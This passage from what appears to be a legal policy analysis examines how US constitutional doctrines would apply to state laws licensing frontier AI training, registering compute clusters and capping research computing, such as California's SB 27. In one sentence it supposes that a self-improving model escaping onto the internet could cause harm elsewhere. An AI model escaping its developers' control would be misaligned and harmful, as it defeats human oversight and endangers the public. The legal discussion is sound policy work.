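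No Supreme Court majority has answered Alito's question, and the Court's refusals to hear two appeals do not settle it. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which backed the railroad, reports in *ALF Amicus Briefs Urge Supreme Court To Revisit State Consent-By-Registration Statutes* that a Philadelphia trial court rejected the Commerce Clause argument. Mallory's lawyers wrote in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the court instead found that the railroad had waived it. The Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case from Minnesota in May 2026, according to WLF's *BNSF v. Lynn* (2026). WLF's *Norfolk Southern v. Mallory* (2026) reports that the Court turned down the railroad's own appeal on 5 October.

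A state drafting a register should therefore avoid such conditions. Suppose registering one cluster meant agreeing to state inspections of all the registrant's clusters nationwide. The state would have little legitimate interest in a machine in Oregon that served none of its residents, so Alito's objection would apply. The in-state register covers only machines inside the state.

### A developer in three states

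Suppose a developer has its offices in San Francisco, rents a cluster of 100,000 chips in Texas and sells its models everywhere, including New York. An engineer in San Francisco starts a training run. The chips in Texas perform the calculations and store the weights, while staff in San Francisco watch for errors and decide when the model is finished. The company then copies the weights to data centres in several states, which process requests from customers in New York.

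The training physically happens in Texas. The test laws count operations, and every operation takes place there. But staff in California make most of the decisions that affect the model's safety, such as which data to use and whether to continue after a worrying test. Nothing happens in New York until the model goes on sale.

| State | Connection | What it could probably license |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The cluster | The training run |
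| California | The company and the staff who direct the run | The decision to start and direct a run from California, though no court is known to have ruled on such a licence |
| New York | Customers | The sale of the model, with some conditions on how the developer made it |

Texas has the clearest claim because states have power over people and property within their borders. California has the same power over the engineers, so it could in principle require a licence to direct a frontier run from San Francisco. The developer might then need approval from both states, but that alone would not invalidate either law, since an oil pipeline that crosses several states may need a permit from each. The developer could avoid the California licence by moving the staff who run the training to Texas, although that would be disruptive.

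Like California in *Ross*, New York has the customers, but the activity that concerns it happens elsewhere. However, the out-of-state rule differs from Proposition 12 in two ways that could help a challenger.

A pork producer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest in other states. A developer cannot divide a training run this way, and training a second model just for New York would mean paying for the run twice. At $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The developer could instead keep its model out of New York, and four justices in *Ross* treated leaving a state's market as one of a producer's options. But it would then lose sales to the state's many customers.

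Proposition 12 also sets a fixed standard, and farmers can breed pigs without prior approval. The out-of-state rule would make a developer wait for a New York official's judgement before starting work in Texas. A court could see this as direct regulation of conduct in another state.

New York could avoid much of this problem by regulating the finished model. It could ban the sale of any frontier model that had not passed specified safety tests, which the developer could run after training. A company that decided to enter New York after training its model could still comply, whereas a rule requiring a licence before training would shut it out. Such a law would be much closer to Proposition 12.

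### How the state schemes compare

| Law | Discrimination | Burden on interstate commerce | Control of conduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-state register | None | A short filing | None |
| In-state licence | None | The state can delay or stop a run, but the developer can train in another state | Little, because the cluster is in the state |
| Out-of-state rule | None on its face | Developers everywhere must wait for approval or leave the state's market | Considerable |
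| SB 27's cap | None apparent | Limits research throughout a company | Considerable |

Clusters that cross a state line complicate the two in-state laws. Suppose a company links 60,000 H100s in Texas to 60,000 in Oklahoma. Together they exceed the laws' threshold, but neither half does alone. If Texas required the owner to register the Texas half because it belonged to a large cluster, the filing would not harm Oklahoma. A Texas licensing requirement that could stop work on the Oklahoma machines would be harder to defend. Texas could reduce the legal risk by counting only the chips inside its borders, but companies could then split clusters to stay below the threshold.

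The table's finding of no discrimination depends on the legislature keeping its law neutral. An exemption for developers headquartered in the state would change that finding, as would evidence that legislators set a threshold just high enough to spare a local company.

### SB 27's company-wide cap

SB 27's cap would presumably count a developer's machines everywhere, so a company could not avoid it by moving research to Texas. Counting machines everywhere would also mean that California regulates research in other states.

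California has a strong answer to any claim of protectionism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, so some of the state's most valuable companies would bear the cost. They can lobby California's legislature, unlike many of the pork producers in *Ross*. The state also has a clear interest in research directed from offices within its borders.

The state's position is weaker against a developer that is based in Seattle, does its research in Virginia and merely has customers in California. Under Proposition 12, farmers could keep their old methods for pork they sold elsewhere. The Seattle company could not keep any of its research outside the cap, even research no Californian would ever use, unless it left the California market.

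Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for four justices in *Ross*, was troubled by laws that force compliance on producers "who do not wish to sell in the regulated market". SB 27 would not go quite that far, because a company could still leave California. But Roberts also noted that a majority in *MITE* had found the nationwide reach of Illinois's takeover law an obvious burden on commerce. A challenger would argue that a nationwide limit on research burdens commerce at least as much.

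California could reply that a model that improved itself in Virginia and escaped onto the internet could cause harm in Los Angeles. The Supreme Court has long accepted that a state may punish some acts outside its borders if they cause harm within it. This reply would be more persuasive if California could show that the danger came from research computing rather than poor security.

The cap is therefore most legally secure for companies that direct their research from California, and least secure for those that only sell there. Legislators could apply it to the first group and require only safety tests and reports from the second. That would give companies a reason to move their research staff out of California, which may be why supporters prefer a wider rule.

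### The link to the state in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers, applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer by the number of computing operations used in training, and a large one by its revenue.

SB 53, read literally, would cover a British developer with no office or customers in California. The American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo for an industry group, argues that a law may be unconstitutional as applied outside the state if it regulates conduct regardless of where it happens. The problem is mostly theoretical for now, because the large developers all sell to Californians. A court could also interpret SB 53 to require a connection to California, since the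 state's courts presume that the legislature does not intend to regulate conduct outside the state.

New York's clause avoids that defect, but it does not limit the law to business in New York. One customer in Buffalo is probably enough to make a model "deployed" in the state, and the developer's safety duties then apply even if it trained the model elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* argues that the debate over state AI laws has paid little attention to such constitutional limits. A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents has little effect on other states. Requiring a training licence because a model has a customer in New York would be much riskier, because the state would then be regulating training done elsewhere.

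SB 27 could include New York's clause with almost no downside. The clause would remove one of the Seattle developer's arguments, but the objection that the cap governs research in Virginia would remain.

### The argument from burden

#### Compliance costs

The venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies and opposes many state AI laws. Its paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that many of these laws impose costs outside the state, even on small developers with no ties to it, that far outweigh the local benefits. This plausibly describes some bills that cover AI in general, but it fits frontier hardware rules poorly, because a company that can spend $140 million on one training run is not small.

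Registration would take each owner a few hours of work. The cost of a licence would depend mainly on delay. If 100,000 H100s stood idle for 30 days at $2 an hour each, the owner would lose $144 million, about the cost of computing for a run of 10^26 operations. Most owners would lose less, because they could serve customers or run smaller jobs while they waited. But a developer whose rival released a model a month earlier might lose far more in sales than in computing time.

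*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compares state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding proposals have failed, while modest laws that mirror the industry's existing practice have passed. A developer that already publishes a safety plan would struggle to show that SB 53 is a heavy burden. The industry has no existing practice like a training licence or a research cap, so a challenger to either would have better evidence of a heavy burden.

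#### Conflicting state rules

Companies often warn of a patchwork of incompatible state laws. The Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law over a similar problem in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required an unusual kind of mudguard on trucks, while at least one other state required a different kind. Switching mudguards took two to four hours and could be dangerous.

Different research caps would not conflict in that way. If California set a cap of 50 per cent and New York one of 25 per cent, a developer could satisfy both by staying below 25 per cent. The drawback is that the stricter state would in effect set the limit for the whole country.

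State laws could conflict directly if one state's minimum exceeded another's maximum. Suppose California used SB 27 to make developers devote 30 per cent of their computing power to risk mitigation, while another state capped all research, including safety research, at 25 per cent. A developer whose risk mitigation consisted entirely of research could not obey both. Neither rule exists, however, and courts are reluctant to strike down a law because of a conflict that may never happen.

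The trucking cases also raise the question of whether AI computing resembles interstate transport. Gorsuch accepted in *Ross* that courts have shown special concern for trucks, trains and other means of interstate transport, but added that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." A cloud company could argue that its clusters are closer to a railway because they serve customers in many states at once. That comparison is reasonable for an emergency shutdown that cuts off a hospital in another state, but less convincing for a limit on training, which can stop one company's project without interrupting anyone else's service.

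#### Moving the work

Training jobs are easier to move between states than data centers are. A developer that rents computing power can copy its data and code to a cluster in another state and train there, if it can find enough free capacity. A state that licensed training could therefore lose business without preventing any training runs.

Under the *Pike* test, the developer's option to compute in another state makes the in-state licence look less burdensome but also less useful. A challenger would emphasise how little safety the state gains if the developer can still sell the model there. The state would answer that it at least controls hazardous work within its borders, and that any loss of business mostly hurts the state itself. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Court held that a law is not invalid merely because it shifts trade from some interstate suppliers to others.

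#### Ordinary product rules

States already regulate many products made elsewhere. Gorsuch mentioned state bans on horsemeat, fireworks and plastic bags, all of which close a market to outside producers. If closing a market were always an excessive burden on interstate commerce, any product legal in one state would have to be legal in all of them.

Critics reply that some markets are too valuable for companies to leave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made this point about California in his separate opinion in *Ross*, and it applies strongly to AI companies based there. Gorsuch answered that a test based on market size would let small states regulate more freely than large ones, although the Constitution treats states as equals.

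This reply is a stronger defense of rules about models on sale than of a research cap. A state ban on fireworks limits what a factory can sell there but leaves it free to make fireworks for other states, whereas SB 27 would limit the research itself.

### Rulings since *Ross* and the debate over AI laws

Courts still reject some state attempts to control business elsewhere. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), a federal appeals court considered a Minnesota law against excessive price increases for generic drugs. The law could apply to a manufacturer's sale to a wholesaler in another state if the drug later reached Minnesota. According to the American Innovators Network memo, the court held that a law controlling the price of wholly out-of-state transactions can be invalid even if it does not discriminate. A state that tried to cap what a Texas data centre charges a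 Nevada customer would face the same problem, but none of the four test laws sets prices.

Disclosure rules have done better in court. California requires large companies that do business there to report their greenhouse gas emissions, including emissions from operations elsewhere. In February 2025 a federal trial judge dismissed a claim that this law and a related one on climate risk regulated conduct outside the state. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it supports the legality of the monthly reports in SB 27, which would cover a company's computing wherever it is.

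Courts have recently decided challenges to state technology laws more often on free speech grounds than under the Commerce Clause. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), for example, the Supreme Court rejected a free speech challenge to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and did not rule on the Commerce Clause. No court is known to have decided a Commerce Clause challenge to a state law on frontier AI.

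In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because a website could not then keep New Yorkers out. Websites can now estimate a visitor's location and apply different rules in each state. An AI company can do the same with a finished model, for instance by blocking some requests in New York, but it cannot use location data to train the model differently for New York.

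Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes President Trump's order against state AI laws as at odds with how the doctrine has developed. *Ross* supports that view for most rules on products, but *Ellison* shows that limits remain.

Frazier (2026) wants courts to go further. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a policy analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that the Constitution treats some questions as "too consequential to be resolved by individual states" and proposes a doctrine that would stop states from obstructing a national approach to AI. He bases it on more than a century of Supreme Court decisions, though he acknowledges that the principle has had no name until now. The *Ross* majority urged "extreme caution" before courts use the Commerce Clause against state laws when Congress has not acted, so the Supreme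 Court would probably have to change its position to adopt his proposal. His argument about national importance is better suited to persuading Congress.

### The state as buyer or owner of computing

A state has more freedom when it buys or sells in a market than when it regulates one. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), South Dakota owned a cement plant and served its own residents first during a shortage. A Wyoming company that had bought from the plant for years lost its supply. The Supreme Court upheld the policy because South Dakota was acting as a seller, and a private seller may choose its customers.

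California could use this freedom through CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 ordered a plan for. If California builds the cluster, it could reserve time for its own universities, charge outsiders more, or refuse to train frontier models on it. It could also require every user to pass a safety review before a run. The review would work like the in-state licence, except that the state would be setting terms for its own machines. New York has similar freedom with the machines it owns through Empire AI.

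That freedom covers the state's own deal with its customer. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber on the condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it. Four justices thought the state had gone beyond selling timber and was regulating what buyers did with it afterwards. California could therefore set rules for a training run on CalCompute, but probably could not make users promise to seek its approval before training later models on private clusters in Texas.

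The state can also set conditions when it buys AI services, such as requiring the developer to report the computing power used to train the model and to submit the model for testing. Refusing to buy from any developer that uses more than half its computing power for research would be legally riskier, because the condition has little to do with the service being bought. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court treated a similar purchasing ban on companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law as regulation, and found that federal law preempted it. A single state contract would also give the state little leverage over a developer with billions of dollars in revenue.

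Tax breaks may give a state more influence over hardware. Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and a state could make registration a condition of the exemption. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so an owner facing a 6 per cent sales tax would save $180 million by registering. The Court does not treat a tax break as buying or selling, so the ordinary Commerce Clause tests would still apply. A condition that applied equally to every large cluster in the state would probably pass them.

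## Speech, search and property objections

A state law can respect federal authority and interstate trade and still violate the rights of the companies it regulates. Cluster owners and AI developers could invoke their rights to free speech, to protection from unreasonable searches, to payment for property the state takes, and to clear and fair laws. Most of these objections concern details that a legislature can fix. The most ambitious objection, that training a model is a form of speech, would put any training licence in doubt.

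### Training as speech

A developer that refused to apply for the in-state licence could argue as follows:

1. Computer code is expression, which the First Amendment protects.
2. Training a model is a way of writing and running code, so it is expression too.
3. A training licence therefore makes a developer get official approval before it speaks, which lawyers call a prior restraint.
4. Courts almost always strike down prior restraints.

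The first step has support from disputes in the 1990s, when federal export rules required a licence to post encryption programs online. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his own program. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It said courts should also consider what the code does when it runs.

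The second step is the weakest. Bernstein and Junger wanted to show their code to other people, whereas a training run communicates nothing while the chips adjust a model's weights. Under the in-state licence, the developer could still publish its training code and describe its methods. A court would therefore probably treat the run as conduct.

The developer's best reply is that a state can restrict speech by restricting what speakers need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The developer could compare computing power to paper and ink, because a finished model produces text shaped by the developer's choices during training. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the licence could survive, because it applies at 10^26 operations whatever the model is for, and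 courts apply intermediate scrutiny, not the strictest test, to laws that burden speech without regard to its content.

A court might not apply that easier test if officials can refuse a licence because a model might express extreme views, since they would then be judging content. The legislature should list grounds for refusal that are unrelated to opinion, such as poor security against theft of the weights. It should also copy the safeguards that the Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which include a short deadline and a quick court decision on any refusal. New York's A3356 would be easy to challenge because it makes applicants pass a character test.

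California's SB 27 does not require advance approval, so the same claim against its cap on research computing is weaker. Its waiting period is more vulnerable to challenge because it would limit what a developer may do with text generated by its own model. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using certain pharmacy records in marketing. California could answer that Vermont was suppressing a sales message to doctors, while SB 27 limits experiments.

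### Public reports as compelled speech

When a state orders a company to publish information, it regulates the company's speech, even if the information is true. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that courts use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what somebody must say, and few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. Advertising is the core example, but some courts include facts that help people decide what to buy or where to invest.
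- A lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. It covers commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", as the Ninth Circuit's *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023) puts it.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient test harder to use. California had required licensed clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about state-funded abortions. The Supreme Court held that the test did not apply, partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

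A developer would argue that strict scrutiny must apply to SB 27's monthly reports because they force it to speak about a controversial danger and have nothing to do with selling anything. Recent rulings by federal courts in the western states suggest that this argument works when a law demands opinions but usually fails when it demands facts about a company's own business.

| Case | What the company had to disclose | Result |
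|---|---|---|
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | How its online services might harm children, in a confidential report | Blocked |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | How it defines hate speech, misinformation and other contested content | Blocked |
| *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) | Drug prices, costs, profits and the reasons for price increases | Upheld |
| *X.AI v. Bonta* (March 2026) | A summary of the data used to train its AI model | In force while xAI appeals |
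| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 2026) | Greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations and energy use | In force while the case continues |
| The same case | Emissions by suppliers and customers, and climate risks to its business | Likely unconstitutional |

*Sanchez* is the closest guide to SB 27. The law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated a company's disclosure of its own emissions as commercial speech because those emissions are facts about its operations that matter to investors, but considered emissions by suppliers and customers too remote. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the climate-risk reporting requirement failed because the reports had to include predictions and value judgements on a contested subject.

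SB 27's figures on how a company divides its computing power resemble figures on the company's own emissions. The weakest premise in a developer's objection to these figures is that reporting them would require it to take a controversial position. It can report that research used 60 per cent of its chip time without agreeing that research is dangerous. A description of what a model can do is also fairly safe from this objection if it reports test results, but less so if it must predict how dangerous the model will become.

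*Sanchez* also makes it harder to close SB 27's outsourcing loophole. If California required developers to report how much AI research their customers do, the rule would resemble the one on suppliers' and customers' emissions.

The developer has a better argument that the computing figures are not commercial speech. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, the judge reasoned that summaries of training data help customers compare models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Few customers would choose a chatbot by the share of computing its developer devotes to research. Investors might care, since research computing costs billions, so California should explain in the bill's findings how investors would use the figures. It would also need evidence that the reports are beneficial. The *Sanchez* majority relied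 on studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent, but no similar study of computing reports is known.

A simple way to reduce the risk would be to have developers file their reports with the Office of Emergency Services, which could then publish them. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the court upheld an Oregon law that worked this way, and noted that courts have repeatedly treated publication by the state as narrower than making a company address the public. But filing with an agency does not protect a law that demands opinions. California lost *NetChoice* even though the reports were confidential.

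The in-state register requires only plain facts, so it would almost certainly survive a free-speech challenge if the state kept the answers confidential. Koh cites a 1995 ruling that rejected a similar claim against a tax form identifying people who make certain cash payments, because the form did not require anyone to spread a message.

Requiring a licence application would probably survive a speech challenge too, if the state did not treat the applicant's own speech as evidence against it. California bars the sale of tobacco products that are not on a state list. Cigar makers objected that the state would presume a cigar was flavoured if its maker described its taste that way. In *Rocky Patel Premium Cigars, Inc. v. Bonta* (Bumatay, 2026), the court refused to block the law, relying on the state's assurance that it would not reject premium cigars because of what their makers said. A licensing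 law should not presume that a model is dangerous because its developer promoted its abilities.

The tests may soon change, because an appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, has urged the court to apply a relaxed standard to accurate information about commercial products. The trial judge had applied the stricter commercial speech test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

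### Demands for customer records

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could spend six months in jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep the records. The inspection rule violated the Fourth Amendment because owners had no chance to ask a neutral official to review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it.

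The Court also described a procedure that would fix the defect. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, and the owner can contest it before complying. If the officer suspects the owner will alter the register in the meantime, police can guard it until the challenge is decided.

California's SB 1047 would have had nearly the same defect. A cloud provider that thought the attorney general's request for customer records was excessive could have refused, but would then have had to defend itself in a penalty suit. California could have argued that this suit was a neutral review. A clause letting providers challenge a request before complying, with no penalty while the challenge was pending, would have avoided the dispute.

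The provider's argument is weakest if a court sees AI computing as a closely regulated industry, whose owners have little reason to expect privacy from inspectors. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It held that hotels did not qualify, although they had long needed licences, because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

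A state might persuade a court that frontier training poses such a risk, particularly after years of detailed safety regulation. It would have more trouble making that case for cloud computing as a whole, since most customers do ordinary work. Even for a closely regulated industry, *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections only if they are necessary and follow rules limiting what inspectors may do. Surprise may be necessary to catch a junkyard with stolen cars, but it adds little when inspectors are checking billing records that the provider must keep anyway.

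Federal law is another reason to draft the law this way. The Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to a government without legal process. A subpoena is enough for names, payment details and internet addresses, but a customer's code and training data usually require a warrant.

The amount of data a state demands also matters. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City ordinance that would have made home-rental websites hand over data on their hosts every month. A state that collected every cloud customer's records each month would risk the same result. A short filing by the owner is much safer. The in-state register is supported by *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000.

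California's AB 1 raises a harder question, because it would place state-assigned evaluators at developers. Federal inspectors work permanently at nuclear plants, but inspection is a condition of the plants' federal licences, and AB 1 creates no licence for training. A developer could also claim compensation under *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organisers. California would reply that the same decision generally exempts reasonable health and safety inspections.

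### Publishing trade secrets

A developer might treat the way it divides its computing power as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that competitors do not know. Such secrets are generally property under state law, and publication can destroy their value, so the developer could argue that publication takes its property and that the state must pay for it.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker argued that the government had taken its property by using and disclosing test data the company had to submit before it could sell its products. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on whether federal law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data.

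| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | Officials would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After 1978 | Officials could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

The weakest premise is therefore that the developer reasonably expected secrecy. A company that files reports under SB 27 will know in advance that the public can read them. It can object that it has no real choice because leaving California would cost too much. Koh rejected a similar objection from drug companies, reasoning that they could stop selling in Oregon if they valued their secrets more than their sales there. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led officials to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, so developers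 might have a stronger claim in Massachusetts than in California.

They would also need to identify the secret. xAI's first attempt to block California's training-data law on this ground failed because the company offered only general allegations and no proof of unique datasets or methods, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

Confidential filing would avoid most claims, provided the state keeps the filings confidential. If a later legislature published old entries, it would recreate the conditions under which Monsanto could win. For public reports, California could copy SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. It could also ask for percentages rounded to the nearest five points, which would show the research share without revealing individual projects.

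### Limits on use as a taking

A cap or a refused licence leaves the chips with their owner but limits what the owner can do with them. Courts judge most such restrictions under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), looking at the owner's financial loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. In that case, the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court held that the city owed the station's owner no compensation, partly because the owner could keep using the building as before.

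The financial loss is usually the weakest part of a cluster owner's claim. If a state refused a licence to the owner of 100,000 H100s, but the owner could still rent them all out at $2 an hour each, the chips would bring in about $1.75 billion a year before running costs. The owner may lose a far more valuable model, but courts compare the property's remaining value with its value before the restriction, and they give little weight to speculative profits.

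The owner's expectations are stronger if it bought the chips before anyone proposed a limit, but the Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of personal property should expect new regulation, which may even make the property worthless. *Lucas* also created an automatic right to payment when a rule removes all economic use of land, but that right probably does not extend to chips. A temporary delay is even harder to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt on building was not automatically a taking, and SB 27's waiting period would probably be much shorter.

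A state faces more risk if it takes computing power for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when the federal government made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. SB 27's possible minimum for risk mitigation is different because developers would keep their chips and the results. A law that gave a tenth of every cluster's time to state universities would look much more like *Horne*. A state that wants such capacity should rent it. Renting 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year.

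A successful takings claim usually wins the owner compensation but leaves the law in force. The state can reduce the chance of having to pay by phasing in a cap, exempting runs already under way, and letting owners use restricted chips for other work.

### Unclear measures

Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids and to set standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses and carries only civil penalties, as SB 27 would. A company would have the most trouble showing that it cannot understand the rule, because large developers employ both engineers and lawyers.

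xAI called the phrase "high-level summary" too vague in California's training-data law. The judge thought this claim would probably fail, The Volokh Conspiracy reports, because the statute followed the phrase with a list of topics and xAI used the disputed word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

A challenger would have a better case against a cluster threshold like SB 1047's, because the same cluster could be above the threshold when its speed is measured in 8-bit operations and below it when measured in 16-bit operations. Specifying the number format would fix this problem.

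SB 27 would let developers choose how to count operations. This weakens the cap, but it also weakens a vagueness claim, because a company would struggle to argue that it does not know which method to use. The boundary between research and risk mitigation is less clear. California could define both terms with examples and let developers ask the Office for a binding answer before reclassifying a project.

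### A law for five companies

Because SB 27 targets only five labs, a developer could argue that the legislature has singled it out for unequal treatment. For ordinary business regulation, equal protection requires only a rational reason for treating some companies differently from others, and the state can say that companies spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research are the most likely to create the danger. Koh also rejected drug makers' complaint that Oregon's reporting law ignored other companies in the supply chain, because governments may address a problem one part at a time.

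The claim becomes stronger if the law burdens speech. The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ink and paper tax partly because an exemption left only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owing anything in its first year. The developer would still have to show that computing is to AI models what ink is to newspapers, and that the threshold targets speakers rather than a hazard. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a federal law that named TikTok and its parent company, because the government had a specific security reason to treat them differently.

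The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. A challenge on this ground would be weakest in showing punishment, because a cap on future research does not condemn anyone for past conduct. A company can also leave the covered group by spending less.

A legislature can protect the law by setting a neutral threshold, applying it to any company that later crosses it, and explaining in its findings why danger rises with research spending. Legislators who describe the bill as payback for a particular company's behaviour would give that company's lawyers their best evidence against it.
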